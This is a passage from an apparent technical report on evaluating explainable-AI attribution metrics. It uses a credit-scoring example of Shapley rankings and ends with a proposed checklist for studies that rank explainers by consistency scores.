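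Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, though neither has any effect alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either unlisted factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The Shapley ranking is defensible if the notice is meant to divide responsibility for the score, but less so if it is meant to help people find errors.

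The choice of reference applicant also depends on the purpose. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying.

Like ROS, SenC and COSE fall outside this framework because they request new explanations for altered inputs (this report's own observation). An extended framework could include them, but its users would also have to justify how they measure the distance between explanations and why an explanation should change with the output at all. The second is easier to justify for contributions than for sensitivities. With this extension, a lender could use a consistency score when choosing an explainer, but a rejected applicant who disputes a notice needs a test of that specific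 notice.

### A reporting protocol

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a standard form for papers that introduce a metric. It concludes from eleven surveys of the field that such papers often don't state what property the metric targets or where its results are valid. The form covers the metric's assumptions, the evidence that it works, its known failures, and how an explainer could score well without giving better explanations. The sample form for the deletion score warns that an explainer could pick features whose removal makes the image look unnatural, which lowers the network's confidence for the wrong reason.

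Gipiškis and Kurasova deliberately prescribe no particular test, and authors can mark a field as not applicable if they explain why. For consistency scores, the results above justify a stricter list. A study that ranks explainers by such a score should:

- state whether the attributions measure sensitivities or contributions, relative to which baseline, and what decision the ranking should inform;
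- give the network, the changes to the input, the replacement values, the similarity measure and the class that each new map explains, together with the network's accuracy on the altered inputs;
- show that the metric ranks explainers correctly on a model with known attributions, including explainers that attach the right values to the wrong features;
- include a constant map, fresh random maps, one reused random map, an edge filter and an explainer that copies the prediction, with the expected result for each written down in advance;
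- repeat the measurement with new masks or transformations and with a second trained copy of the network, and report how often individual images agree on the order of the explainers;
- vary the replacement value, the strength of the changes and the similarity measure one at a time, and report every ranking, including those that differ from the main result;
- give the number of usable comparisons and the separate parts of any combined score, such as K and C for COSE;
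- report at least one fidelity measure, and if it favours a different explainer, say which result decides the matter and why.

The known-answer models and fake explainers add little computation, except with explainers that are slow to run. The repetitions take a lot of compute for a metric as slow as SenC. A study with limited compute could run the repetitions on fewer images, because a small standard error doesn't make a ranking more useful if the ranking changes with the masks or the trained copy.
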